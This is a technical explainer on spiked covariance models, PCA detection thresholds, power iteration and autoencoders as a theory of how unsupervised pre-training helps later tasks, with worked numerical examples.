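# Spiked covariance models and power iteration as a theory of unsupervised pre-training

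## The setting: unlabelled data, a dominant direction and a hidden concept

Unsupervised pre-training means training a model on unlabelled data before training it on labelled examples of the target task. BERT, a language model from 2018, first learned to fill in words masked out of ordinary text. After this stage, engineers typically replace the model's last layer with a new output for the task, such as a classifier, and continue training from the pre-trained weights. *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025) describes the hope that the model already has useful features by then and so needs fewer labelled examples.

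It is not obvious why unsupervised pre-training should help with a later task. The task depends on some concept, such as whether an answer is harmful, but the pre-training data has no labels for that concept. Anything the model learns about it during pre-training has to come from the statistical structure of the raw data. The spiked covariance model is a setting simple enough to calculate exactly how much can be learned this way. It represents the data as noise plus extra variance along one direction, and pre-training as the search for that direction. The concept is also represented as a direction, which may differ from the direction of extra variance.

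### Covariance, eigenvectors and principal components

As an example, the four data points (1.8, 2.4), (−1.8, −2.4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) have mean zero. The squares of the first coordinate average 1.94, those of the second average 3.06, and the product of the two coordinates averages 1.92. The sample covariance matrix S therefore has rows (1.94, 1.92) and (1.92, 3.06). Its positive off-diagonal entry means the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

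S also gives the variance in directions other than the axes. The variance along a unit vector w is the average of (w·x)² over the data, which equals wᵀSw. Along the horizontal axis this is 1.94. It is largest along (0.6, 0.8), where it is 4.5. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by S gives (2.7, 3.6), which is the same vector stretched by a factor of 4.5. A vector that a matrix stretches without turning is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. The other eigenvector of S is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the first, with eigenvalue 0.5.

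Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix and keeps those with the largest eigenvalues. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, trace the method to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. Computers made it routine. In the early 1950s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used PCA on MIT's Whirlwind computer to summarize air pressure readings from 64 American stations. If (0.6, 0.8) is an eigenvector, so is (−0.6, −0.8), so PCA finds a line but doesn't determine which direction along it is positive.

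Four other points from the same source would have given a different S. S is an estimate of the population covariance matrix, Σ, and approaches it as the number of points grows while the dimension stays fixed. When the dimension is as large as the number of points, S can be far from Σ. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, drew ten samples in ten dimensions from pure noise, where every population eigenvalue is 1. The sample eigenvalues ranged from 0.003 to 3.07, and someone who saw only the largest might have mistaken it for structure.

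### One spike in a field of noise

In the spiked covariance model the data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

Σ = I + λvvᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, v is a unit vector called the spike, and λ > 0 is the latent signal strength. A Gaussian vector has variance wᵀΣw along any unit vector w; Perry (2009), in *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning*, builds this rule into the definition of the multivariate normal distribution. Putting in the spiked Σ gives

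wᵀ(I + λvvᵀ)w = w·w + λ(w·v)² = 1 + λ(w·v)².

The variance is 1 in every direction perpendicular to v and 1 + λ along v. In other directions, it depends only on the angle to v. The spike v is the top eigenvector of Σ, so PCA would recover it exactly, up to sign, with unlimited data in a fixed dimension.

The same model has a second form that is easier to picture. Each sample is

x = z + √λ·s·v,

where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and s is one more standard normal number, independent of z. The noise z contributes I to the covariance. The second term contributes λvvᵀ, because s² averages 1, and the cross terms average zero. A sample, in other words, is noise plus a random multiple of v. Johnstone and Paul give electrocardiograms as an example: each heartbeat is the average beat, plus a few characteristic patterns in random amounts, plus measurement error. Xu, Krzakala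 and Zdeborová (2025), in *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, call the model the canonical one for unsupervised learning in high dimension. (Their λ multiplies the signal itself, so one has to square it to get the λ used here.)

The spike can have much more variance than any perpendicular direction and still account for little of the total. With d = 1,000 and λ = 3, the variance along v is four times that along any perpendicular direction, but the spike contributes only 3 of the 1,003 units of total variance, about 0.3 per cent. No single sample reveals the spike, but averaging over many samples may. In high dimension, however, the top principal component carries no information about v if λ is below a detection threshold.

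Johnstone introduced the name "spiked" in the 2001 paper for a practical reason. He had 162 recordings of one speech sound from about 50 men, each converted to a power spectrum at 256 points. Three eigenvalues of the sample covariance were much larger than the others. Johnstone wanted to know whether a few large population eigenvalues would inflate the rest of the sample eigenvalues, so he defined a model with a fixed number of eigenvalues above 1 and all the others equal to 1. The simplest case has a single spike.

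The speech data did not fit a model with three spikes. Johnstone found that the fourth eigenvalue was 3,447, while the 99th percentile under noise alone was about 1,768, and he continued the same argument down to the twelfth eigenvalue. In real data, the eigenvalues often decline gradually, whereas the model has one large eigenvalue and the rest are equal. Johnstone and Paul defend the model as a plausible idealization that is relatively easy to manage, which seems about right. It gives exact answers, but these will probably be less accurate for real networks.

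### The concept and its distance from the spike

The later task needs labels, and the usual choice in this literature is the single-index model:

y = f(v*·x).

The label y depends on the input x only through z, the projection of x onto a unit vector v*, called the concept direction. A nonlinear function f turns z into the label. Jones-McCormick and colleagues add random noise to y and assume that the learner knows f and has to find v*. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form without the noise. One of its examples is f(z) = z³ − 3z. If z has variance 1, the best straight line through these labels is flat, so a learner looking for a linear trend finds none, even though the labels depend only on z. A good starting direction is useful for learning this kind of concept.

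In both papers, the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same spiked distribution. Some such structure is necessary because, if Σ were the identity, the inputs would be distributed the same way in every direction, and unlabelled examples could not help distinguish v* from any other candidate. The spike breaks this symmetry. Whether this helps to find v* depends on how close v is to v*, which the strength of the spike does not determine.

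The planar example can help distinguish three directions that are easy to confuse. Suppose the population behind the four points has dominant direction v = (0.8, 0.6) and λ = 3, so that Σ has rows (2.92, 1.44) and (1.44, 2.08). Suppose also that the concept is the first coordinate, v* = (1, 0). PCA on the four points gave the learned direction v̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Quantity | Definition | What determines it | In the example |
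|---|---|---|---|
| Latent signal strength, λ | Extra variance along v | The data source | 3 |
| Task alignment, ρ | Absolute value of v·v* | The choice of task | 0.8 |
| Overlap | Absolute value of v̂·v | λ, the number of unlabelled samples and the learning method | 0.96 |

Signal strength measures how visible the spike is, task alignment measures how relevant it is to the task, and overlap measures how well the learner has found it. When signal strength λ is large but task alignment ρ is 0, pre-training fully recovers the spike but contributes nothing to the task.

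The task requires v̂ to be close to v*. In the example their inner product is 0.6, which is the sum of ρ times the overlap, 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768, and a correction of −0.168 from the parts of v̂ and v* perpendicular to the spike. In the plane those parts must lie on the same line, and here they point in opposite directions. In high dimension the error in v̂ has no preferred direction away from the spike, so it is almost perpendicular to the rest of v*, and the correction vanishes. Yao and colleagues prove that in this limit, with the sign of v̂ chosen correctly, its alignment with the concept tends to ρ times the overlap.

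Because the alignment with the concept is this product, it can only approach ρ as more unlabelled data pushes the overlap towards 1. Unlabelled data also cannot reveal ρ, because the distribution of x depends on v and λ but not on v*. A task with v* = v and a task with v* perpendicular to v have the same distribution of unlabelled data. The variance along the concept direction is 1 + λρ² by the formula above, but measuring it requires knowing v*. In this model, the value of pre-training therefore depends on whether, in real data, the directions of greatest variation are also directions that people later care about.

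### Reading the spike as a concept

The reason given for believing this of language models is the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, states it as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to linear directions in activation space, the space of numbers a network computes internally for an input. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) collects the standard evidence. Subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", as if one direction stood for gender. Researchers can also often detect a concept with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. One such probe tracks whether a model's output is in French.

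The pattern also has some theoretical support. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) set up a simple model of text with hidden concepts and showed that next-word prediction and gradient descent together favour linear representations of those concepts. They confirmed some of the predictions on Meta's LLaMA-2.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis by writing a network's hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If one concept varies in strength from input to input and the others are treated as noise, the sum has the form of the spiked model, z + √λ·s·v. Yao and colleagues make this connection, taking v as the dominant concept and citing earlier findings that most of the variance in pre-trained language models' activations lies in a few directions.

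The argument has two gaps. A concept can have its own direction without that direction having high variance, because a concept that appears rarely or changes the activations only slightly adds little to the covariance. A direction might also have high variance because of something like sentence length. The linear representation hypothesis could therefore be true even if the largest spike were unrelated to any concept of interest.

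The other gap is that the hypothesis describes directions in a network that is at least partly trained, whereas the model places the spike in the data that pre-training starts from. Yao and colleagues use the geometry that pre-training produces to motivate an assumption about its input. That may be harmless if x is taken to be an intermediate representation, but it means that the evidence from activations does not directly support the model's account of how pre-training works.

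The hypothesis is also not fully settled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* notes that interpretability researchers often assume it or invoke it informally. The claim that v represents a concept is best treated as an assumption to be tested. The mathematics of the spiked model doesn't depend on this assumption, but any conclusion about language models needs it or something close to it.

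### Weak supervisors, and the cases ahead

One of the later tasks involves weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on labels from a weaker model becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term for experiments with pre-trained language models, as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In the single-index setting, the weak supervisor labels the data using an imperfect direction in place of v*, and the strong model succeeds if its error on the true labels is lower than the supervisor's.

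The first cases cover detecting v, then power iteration and the networks that behave like it, then supervised training that starts from v̂, with true or weak labels. The remaining cases cover masked prediction, contrastive learning and nonlinear autoencoders in place of PCA, the training checkpoints of the language models Pythia and OLMo, and whether high-variance directions in deep networks represent concepts at all.

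## How strong the signal must be before unlabelled data reveal its direction

In pure noise, every direction has a population variance of 1. With 500 samples in 1,000 dimensions, the sample variance along a direction picked in advance will usually be within about 0.06 of that value. PCA instead searches the whole space for the direction of greatest sample variance, and in a space that large, 500 random points happen to be very spread out along some directions. The greatest sample variance, which is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, is about 5.8.

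Other eigenvalues have to be small to make up for it, because the eigenvalues add up to the total sample variance, about 1,000. Since 500 samples span at most 500 dimensions, half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the other half average about 2.

If d and the number of samples n grow together, with α_u = n/d held constant, the spread of the eigenvalues settles into a fixed shape, which Marčenko and Pastur worked out in 1967. The non-zero eigenvalues lie between a = (1 − 1/√α_u)² and b = (1 + 1/√α_u)², with density

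α_u √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πx),

and the largest one tends to the upper edge, b. With α_u = 0.5 the range is 0.17 to 5.83. With one sample per dimension it is 0 to 4, which fits Johnstone's ten-by-ten noise sample. With 100 samples per dimension it narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21.

A spike of strength λ = 1 doubles the variance along v, from 1 to 2. With 100 samples per dimension, an eigenvalue near 2 would be well above those produced by noise. But if there is only half a sample per dimension, noise alone produces hundreds of directions with sample variance around 2 or more, and PCA cannot distinguish v from them.

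### The transition

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, asked how large a population eigenvalue has to be before it pulls a sample eigenvalue out of the noise. Translated into the notation used here, their answer is that the top sample eigenvalue tends to

- (1 + 1/√α_u)², if λ is below 1/√α_u;
- (1 + λ)(1 + 1/(α_u λ)), if λ is above 1/√α_u.

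The first expression is the upper edge for pure noise and doesn't contain λ, so a spike below the threshold doesn't affect the limiting value of the top eigenvalue. The two expressions agree at λ = 1/√α_u, and the eigenvalue then rises above the edge as λ grows. Its random fluctuations shrink like n^(−2/3) below the threshold and like n^(−1/2) above it.

The proof covered complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions. Baik and colleagues conjectured that the critical value was the same for real data. They wrote that this value came out of the details of the computation and that they did not yet have an intuitive explanation for it. Statisticians soon settled the real case. The threshold is now called the BBP transition, after the three authors' initials.

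For pre-training the eigenvalue matters less than the eigenvector, because the eigenvector is what the later task inherits. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*, worked out the behaviour of both for real Gaussian data. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, gives the result in a convenient form that also covers fewer samples than dimensions. Above the threshold,

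(v̂·v)² → (α_u λ² − 1) / (α_u λ² + λ),

and below it (v̂·v)² → 0. The overlap is the square root of this. The latent variable s need not be Gaussian for Nadler's theorem. It needs mean zero, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment.

Physicists had derived the transition earlier, in 1994, when Biehl and Mietzner, and separately Watkin and Nadal, used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that is usually reliable but not rigorous. Physicists call it "retarded learning" because, for a given λ and in the limit of large d, the overlap stays at zero for the first d/λ² samples and only then begins to rise. Halving the signal strength therefore quadruples the number of samples needed to start learning. In 1,000 dimensions, learning a spike with λ = 1 takes more than 1,000 samples, and learning one with λ = 0.1 takes more than 100,000.

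These results apply when the data's dimension d is comparable to the number of samples n. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes in passing that if n grows much faster than d, the threshold 1/√α_u shrinks to zero and every spike eventually becomes visible. A very large pre-training set can therefore reveal a spike of strength λ, provided n is large relative to d/λ².

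### Where the threshold comes from

Nadler starts with a rough argument that PCA should fail to detect the spike when the signal eigenvalue is about as large as the largest noise eigenvalue. Taking the signal eigenvalue to be roughly λ + 1 + 1/α_u and setting the two equal gives a threshold of λ = 2/√α_u. This is twice the true threshold, but it scales correctly with the number of samples.

The exact argument uses coordinates in which v is the first axis. The top-left entry of the sample covariance matrix is then the sample variance along v, which is close to 1 + λ. The block for the other coordinates contains only noise, so its eigenvalues μ_j follow the Marčenko–Pastur distribution. The remaining entries b_j are the sample covariances between the data's component along v and its component along the j-th eigenvector of the noise block. They are zero in the population, but in a finite sample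 the noise correlates slightly with the signal by chance, and b_j² averages (1 + λ)μ_j/n.

A matrix of this form (a corner, a border and a diagonal) has eigenvalues t that solve

t − (1 + λ) = Σ_j b_j² / (t − μ_j).

In the limit the sum becomes (1 + λ)/α_u times the average of μ/(t − μ) over the noise eigenvalues. Dividing through by 1 + λ gives

t/(1 + λ) = 1 + (1/α_u) × average of μ/(t − μ).

With one sample per dimension (α_u = 1), the noise eigenvalues stop at 4, so the spike has its own eigenvalue if this equation has a solution above 4. The left side rises with t and the right side falls, so they cross above 4 only if the left side is lower at t = 4. There the average is 1, so the right side is 2, and the left side is 4/(1 + λ). The spike therefore has its own eigenvalue when 4/(1 + λ) < 2, or λ > 1, which agrees with the threshold 1/√α_u at α_u = 1.

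The same quantities give the overlap. The eigenvector belonging to t has a component of 1 along v and b_j/(t − μ_j) along the j-th noise direction, before rescaling to unit length. The squared overlap is therefore

1 / (1 + Σ_j b_j² / (t − μ_j)²).

When t is far above the noise eigenvalues, the sum is small and the eigenvector lies close to v. As t falls to the edge of the noise spectrum, the denominators for the largest noise eigenvalues shrink towards zero and the sum grows without limit, so the overlap falls continuously to zero. A spike slightly above the threshold therefore gives a direction only slightly better than a random one.

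The chance correlations b_j push the top eigenvalue above 1 + λ, which helps it exceed the noise eigenvalues, and they also tilt the eigenvector away from v. PCA can therefore detect a spike whose own variance, 1 + λ, is below the largest noise eigenvalue, but the direction it returns is then a mixture of signal and noise.

The threshold 1/√α_u applies when noise is equal in every direction. Nadler also treats noise whose variance differs between coordinates. When dimensions far outnumber samples, the critical size of the signal, relative to the average noise variance, rises by a factor of about √(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the noise variances divided by their mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the signal has to be about 1.4 times as strong. Real spectra often decline gradually, as Johnstone's speech data did, so the threshold for real data is probably higher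 than 1/√α_u.

### An example with 500 samples

Suppose d = 1,000 and n = 500, so α_u = 0.5. The detection threshold is then 1/√0.5 ≈ 1.41, and the noise edge is about 5.83. The last column of the table is for a later task whose concept has a task alignment of ρ = 0.65 with the spike.

| Signal strength λ | Population variance along v | Top sample eigenvalue | Overlap with the spike | Alignment with the concept (ρ = 0.65) |
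|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 6 | 8.40 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 16 | 18.13 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

For λ = 2, the squared overlap is (0.5 × 4 − 1)/(0.5 × 4 + 2) = 0.25, so the overlap is 0.50. The sample variance along v itself is only about 3, far below the 5.83 that noise can reach. PCA still partly recovers v because it can combine v with noise directions that happen to correlate with the signal, and the combination has a variance of 6. But someone looking at the eigenvalues would see a largest value of 6.00 next to a noise edge of 5.83 and might dismiss the difference. If they took 6.00 as the population variance along v, they would overestimate it by a factor of two.

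Most of the benefit of a stronger signal comes soon after the threshold. Raising λ from 2 to 5 adds 0.31 to the overlap, while raising it from 5 to 15 adds only 0.12.

The zeros in the first row are limiting values. In 1,000 dimensions, even a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, with v. The transition is also not perfectly sharp at finite size. In one of Nadler's simulations, with 50 samples in 200 dimensions, the overlap declined smoothly as the noise increased, then dropped suddenly when an eigenvalue due to noise became larger than the one due to the signal. He calls this "loss of tracking". It happened at a signal strength equivalent to λ ≈ 2.3, close to the limiting formula's threshold of 2, so the theory seems to be a decent guide even for fairly small problems.

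A second simulation added samples one at a time, with 600 dimensions and λ = 4. The limiting threshold is about 38 samples. At 77 samples, about twice the threshold, a noise eigenvalue briefly became the largest and the overlap collapsed. The overlap then recovered to about 0.5 as more samples were added. This close to the threshold, a little extra data can temporarily make the learned direction much worse.

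### From the spike to the concept

The last column of the table gives the limit that Yao and colleagues prove, which is the overlap multiplied by ρ. In a finite dimension d, the parts of v̂ and v* perpendicular to the spike v add a correction. These parts have lengths √(1 − r²) and √(1 − ρ²), where r is the overlap. The error in v̂ is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to v, so the correction is typically about √(1 − r²) √(1 − ρ²) / √d. For λ = 5, the product is 0.81 × 0.65 = 0.53, and the correction is about ±0.014.

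The learned direction's alignment with the concept cannot exceed 0.65, even with a stronger spike or more unlabelled data. With λ = 1 and d = 1,000, 2,000 samples give an alignment of 0.38, 10,000 give 0.59 and 100,000 give 0.64, after which more data could add at most 0.01. Even if the spike were known exactly, the learned direction would still be 49 degrees away from the concept, and labels are needed to close that gap.

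At λ = 2 the overlap is the weaker factor in the product, so more unlabelled data would help a lot. At λ = 15 the overlap is already 0.94, so a task or data source with a better ρ would help much more than extra unlabelled data.

PCA can keep more than one component. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analysed a learner that keeps the top m components of spiked unlabelled data, then fits a linear regression on separate labelled data. When unlabelled data were plentiful and labels scarce, it was best to compress as far as possible. When unlabelled data were limited, keeping more components generalized better. This makes sense given the formulas above, since near the threshold the top component captures little of v, and keeping only that component would discard most of the signal.

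### What the threshold does not forbid

The threshold applies to the top principal component of the sample covariance matrix. It is tempting to read it as a limit on what anyone could learn from the data, and for a learner with no other information that is roughly correct. Monasson (2016), in *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information*, considered learners that sample a direction according to how well it explains the data, including one that weights the evidence exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. With no prior information about v, the overlap is zero below the threshold for all of them. (The calculation uses the replica method, so it isn't a proof.)

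Prior information about v helps below the threshold, where each of the d sample eigenvectors has an overlap of only about 1/√d with v. *Estimating the principal components of correlation matrices from all their empirical eigenvectors* (2015) shows that using all of them together, along with the knowledge that v has some large entries, gives a better estimate than any one alone. Other researchers have proved that knowing all the entries of v are non-negative also lowers the threshold.

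Monasson estimates how much knowing that v has large entries could reduce the data needed to find it. For λ = 0.5, PCA needs more than four samples per dimension. In the extreme case where v has all its weight on a single coordinate, the predicted requirement falls to about 0.15 samples per dimension if the learner favours directions with large entries to the right degree. The advantage disappears for strong spikes, at around λ = 4.3.

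Labels can help too, even when there are too few to solve the problem alone. *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification* (Azar and Nadler, 2024) gives a clear example with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is x = yμ + z, where z is standard Gaussian noise and μ is an unknown vector with squared length λ. The covariance of x is I + μμᵀ, which is the spiked model with v along μ. The hidden variable s is the label, so the spike and the concept coincide and ρ = 1. The paper also assumes that only k of the d entries of μ are non-zero and that the learner knows k.

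The algorithm first subtracts the average labelled input of one class from that of the other, which gives a noisy estimate of 2μ. With few labels, this estimate is too noisy to identify the k relevant coordinates, but their entries tend to be larger than most, so the algorithm discards all coordinates with small entries. Next it runs PCA on the remaining coordinates of the unlabelled data and keeps the k coordinates with the largest entries in the top eigenvector. A final PCA on those k coordinates gives the direction, and the labels determine its sign.

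The detection threshold explains why the screening helps. The simulations use d = 100,000, k = 100 and λ = 3. Ordinary PCA would need more than 100,000/9, or about 11,000, unlabelled samples to begin to detect the spike. With 1,000 samples, the number of samples per dimension, α_u, is 0.01 and the threshold is 10, well above λ. If the labels make it possible to discard 95,000 coordinates without losing any of the 100 that matter, the signal strength is still 3, but there are now 0.2 samples per dimension and the threshold falls to 2.24. PCA can then begin to detect the spike without more unlabelled data. The labelled and unlabelled samples are independent, so the screening does not distort the noise in the remaining coordinates.

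Azar and Nadler prove that, for a certain range of sample sizes, the algorithm finds nearly all the relevant coordinates and its error approaches the best possible as d grows. In that range, no method using only the labelled examples can do better than chance in the worst case. Under the limiting theory, the simulated problem requires about 460 labels if there are no unlabelled data, and Azar and Nadler used 200 in their main experiment. Averaged over 50 runs, their methods came close to the lowest achievable error of about 4.2 per cent, while methods that used only labelled or only unlabelled data did much worse.

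The claim about unlabelled data alone is weaker. In principle, a number of unlabelled samples proportional to k is enough to find the relevant coordinates, but all known fast algorithms need a number proportional to k². Azar and Nadler study sample sizes between these two and claim that no fast method can succeed there with unlabelled data alone. This is still an open question, because their claim relies on the low-degree conjecture, which says roughly that if no simple polynomial of the data can distinguish signal from noise, then no algorithm with a feasible running time can either. Many theorists accept the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

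The benefit of combining labelled and unlabelled data also depends on sparsity. Azar and Nadler cite a result that without sparsity, no method can beat both the best labelled-only and the best unlabelled-only error rates. A direction is sparse only relative to a choice of coordinates. If v is spread evenly over all of them, the labels have no coordinates to screen out.

Changing the pre-training objective does not guarantee a lower threshold. In *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression*, Wortsman, Gerace and colleagues (2026) find that a linear version of masked prediction on spiked data has its transition at the same signal strength as PCA. The formulas in this section describe the top eigenvector but do not give the number of steps an algorithm needs to compute it.

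## Power iteration and the networks that learn in the same way

In a million dimensions, the sample covariance matrix S has a trillion entries, too many for most machines to store. Power iteration finds its top eigenvector without storing S. Richard von Mises and Hilda Pollaczek-Geiringer published the method in 1929. It starts from an arbitrary unit vector w, multiplies it by the matrix, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The product Sw is the average of (w·x)x over the data, so each step needs one pass through the data and memory for a few vectors.

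The multiplication turns w towards v because it stretches the part of w along the spike more than the rest. Let θ be the angle between w and v, so that w = cos θ · v + sin θ · u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The true covariance matrix leaves u unchanged and multiplies v by 1 + λ:

(I + λvvᵀ)w = (1 + λ) cos θ · v + sin θ · u.

The tangent of the angle θ is the length of the perpendicular part divided by the length of the part along v. Each step therefore divides the tangent by 1 + λ, and rescaling doesn't change it. The overlap with v is 1/√(1 + tan²θ).

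In 200 dimensions, a random starting vector typically has an overlap of about 0.07 with v, which corresponds to a tangent of about 14. The table gives the tangent after each step, with the overlap in brackets.

| Step | λ = 5 | λ = 15 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 (0.071) | 14.1 (0.071) | 14.1 (0.071) |
| 1 | 2.35 (0.391) | 0.88 (0.750) | 0.46 (0.910) |
| 2 | 0.39 (0.931) | 0.055 (0.998) | 0.015 (1.000) |
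| 3 | 0.065 (0.998) | 0.0034 (1.000) | 0.0005 (1.000) |
| 4 | 0.011 (1.000) | 0.0002 (1.000) | 0.00002 (1.000) |

Bringing the tangent down to ε takes about ln(√d/ε)/ln(1 + λ) steps. The dimension matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. Going from 200 dimensions to 200 million adds only about four steps at λ = 5. An unlucky start also matters little. With d = 200 and λ = 5, about one random start in ten has a tangent above 112, which adds roughly one step. Weak signals take more steps, since ln(1 + λ) is close to λ when λ is small. With λ = 0.1 and d = 200, reaching a tangent of 0.1 takes about 52 steps.

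### Too few steps and too little data

These figures assume that the learner can multiply by the true covariance matrix. With finite data it can only multiply by S, so the vector converges to v̂, the top eigenvector of S, instead of v. In the earlier example with 500 samples, 1,000 dimensions and λ = 2, the top eigenvalue of S was 6.00, the noise edge was 5.83, and v̂ had an overlap of 0.50 with v.

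The small gap between those eigenvalues also slows the computation. In 1,000 dimensions, the angle between a random starting w and the top eigenvector has a tangent of about 32. On the true matrix, each step divides the tangent by 3, so w comes within 45 degrees of v after about 3 steps. On S, each step is guaranteed to divide the tangent of the angle to v̂ by only 6.00/5.83, or about 1.03. At that rate, w takes about 120 steps to come within 45 degrees of v̂.

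The 120 steps are a worst case, in which the whole perpendicular part of w lies along the noise eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A random start spreads it over all 999 eigenvectors other than v̂. About half of these have an eigenvalue of zero, so the components of w along them vanish after one step. Averaging over the Marčenko–Pastur distribution of noise eigenvalues gives about 15 steps for a typical start. Reaching a tangent of 0.1 takes about 60 steps, compared with 5 or 6 on the true matrix. These counts will vary a lot between samples of this size, because the top eigenvalue fluctuates by about 0.13, which is most of the eigenvalue gap.

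The learned direction can therefore be poor because the algorithm has taken too few steps or because it has too little data. More steps bring w closer to v̂ but don't change v̂, so in the example a thousand more steps would still leave the overlap with v at about 0.50. More data brings v̂ closer to v, and with 5,000 samples the overlap rises to 0.93. The worst-case count also falls from 120 steps to about 8, because the top eigenvalue (3.30) is now well above the noise edge (2.09).

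Below the detection threshold, power iteration still converges, but to a noise direction. Nothing in a run of the algorithm shows whether v̂ is a good estimate.

### Learning from a stream

A network in pre-training usually sees a few examples at a time and updates its weights after each batch. The simplest version of this for PCA is Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja proposed in 1982 as a model of a single neuron. After each example x, the learner adds a small multiple η of (w·x)x to w and rescales. For small η, rescaling amounts to subtracting η(w·x)²w, so the update is

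w ← w + η(w·x)[x − (w·x)w].

Averaged over the data, this is a step of power iteration on the matrix I + ηΣ, which has the same eigenvectors as Σ. Its eigenvalues are close together, so each example shrinks the tangent only slightly, multiplying it by about 1 − ηλ. As η approaches zero, w follows the differential equation that *Attention-based PCA* (Maulen-Soto and Boyer, 2026) calls Oja's flow.

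The learning rate η sets a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Once w is near v, individual examples keep perturbing it, so some error remains however many steps are taken at a fixed learning rate. In a small-noise approximation, the tangent of the angle between w and v settles at about √(ηd(1 + λ)/(2λ)). With d = 200, λ = 5 and η = 0.001, it reaches this level, about 0.35, after roughly 740 examples. Cutting η to 0.0001 lowers the tangent to 0.11, but each example then moves w only a tenth as far.

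*The Noisy Power Method* (Hardt and Price, 2013) treats errors of this kind in general. In its model, every multiplication adds an error g, so w becomes Σw + g before rescaling. The error can come from sampling, missing entries or noise added deliberately to protect privacy. A step on the sample covariance S is the special case where g = (S − Σ)w.

For a single spike, their theorem puts two conditions on the error at every step. The error's length must be at most ελ/5, where ε is the target for the tangent and is below 1/2. Its component along v must be at most λ/5 times the overlap of the starting vector, or roughly λ/(5√d). The second condition protects the starting overlap, which is so small that an error pointing the wrong way along v could cancel it. Errors with no preferred direction usually satisfy this condition easily. If both conditions hold, the tangent falls to ε within a number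 of steps proportional to (1 + λ)/λ × log(√d/ε), and stays there.

Hardt and Price apply this to a streaming method that divides the samples into batches and takes one step on each. In the spiked model with one spike, their bound on the number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

(1 + λ)³d / (ε²λ³).

For weak signals, the number of samples needed grows like d/λ³, whereas PCA on the full dataset begins to detect the spike at d/λ² samples. The extra factor of 1/λ comes from using fresh data for each of the roughly 1/λ steps. The d/λ³ count is an upper bound, so a streaming learner may need fewer samples.

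The theorem does not cover the example with 500 samples, because the error in the first step has a length of about 1.4 and the theorem allows at most 0.2. PCA still reaches an overlap of 0.50, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but far from necessary.

Iterating on several vectors at once reduces the dependence on the gap. *An Improved Gap-Dependency Analysis of the Noisy Power Method* (2016) proves that the speed can depend on an eigenvalue further down the list instead of the second-largest. In the 500-sample example, the tenth-largest noise eigenvalue is about 5.2, so the ratio that determines the speed would be about 1.15 instead of 1.03 for a learner that tracks ten vectors. Tracking more vectors speeds up the search for v̂ but does not bring v̂ closer to v.

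Another way to avoid the gap is to use a weaker measure of success. *Gap-free Differentially Private PCA for Gaussian Data* (2026) measures the variance along w instead of the angle between w and the top eigenvector. Its bound on the missing variance has one term proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, and another that depends only on the noise and does not shrink with more steps. The gap does not appear in the bound because a direction with almost the largest variance counts as almost correct. This is reasonable for compressing data, but much less so for pre-training. In the 500-sample example, a pure noise direction that carries no information about v can come within 3 per cent of the largest variance.

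### Networks that reconstruct their input

Yao and colleagues use power iteration in place of pre-training in a simulation. The case for this is that several kinds of network learn principal components during training, at least under certain conditions.

The simplest such network is the linear autoencoder, which compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs an approximation of the input from them. With one hidden unit and the same unit vector w for both stages, it compresses x to w·x and reconstructs it as (w·x)w. The squared error is |x|² − (w·x)². Averaged over the data, this is the total variance minus the variance along w, so v̂ gives the smallest error. Gradient descent with step size η adds 2ηSw to w, and if w is then rescaled to unit length, each step is exactly a step of power iteration on I + 2ηS.

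Bourlard and Kamp connected autoencoders to PCA in 1988, and Baldi and Hornik developed the connection a year later. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) cites Baldi and Hornik for the fact that adding a hidden layer makes the problem non-convex, even when every unit is linear. Baldi and Hornik also proved that the linear autoencoder has no poor local minima, which can trap gradient descent in other non-convex problems.

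With several hidden units, the match with PCA is looser. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, point out that rotating or stretching the hidden values doesn't change the reconstruction if the decoder undoes it. So although a linear autoencoder with m hidden units finds the space spanned by the top m principal components, each unit can be an arbitrary mixture of them. If one component is a concept that matters later, no single unit has to represent it.

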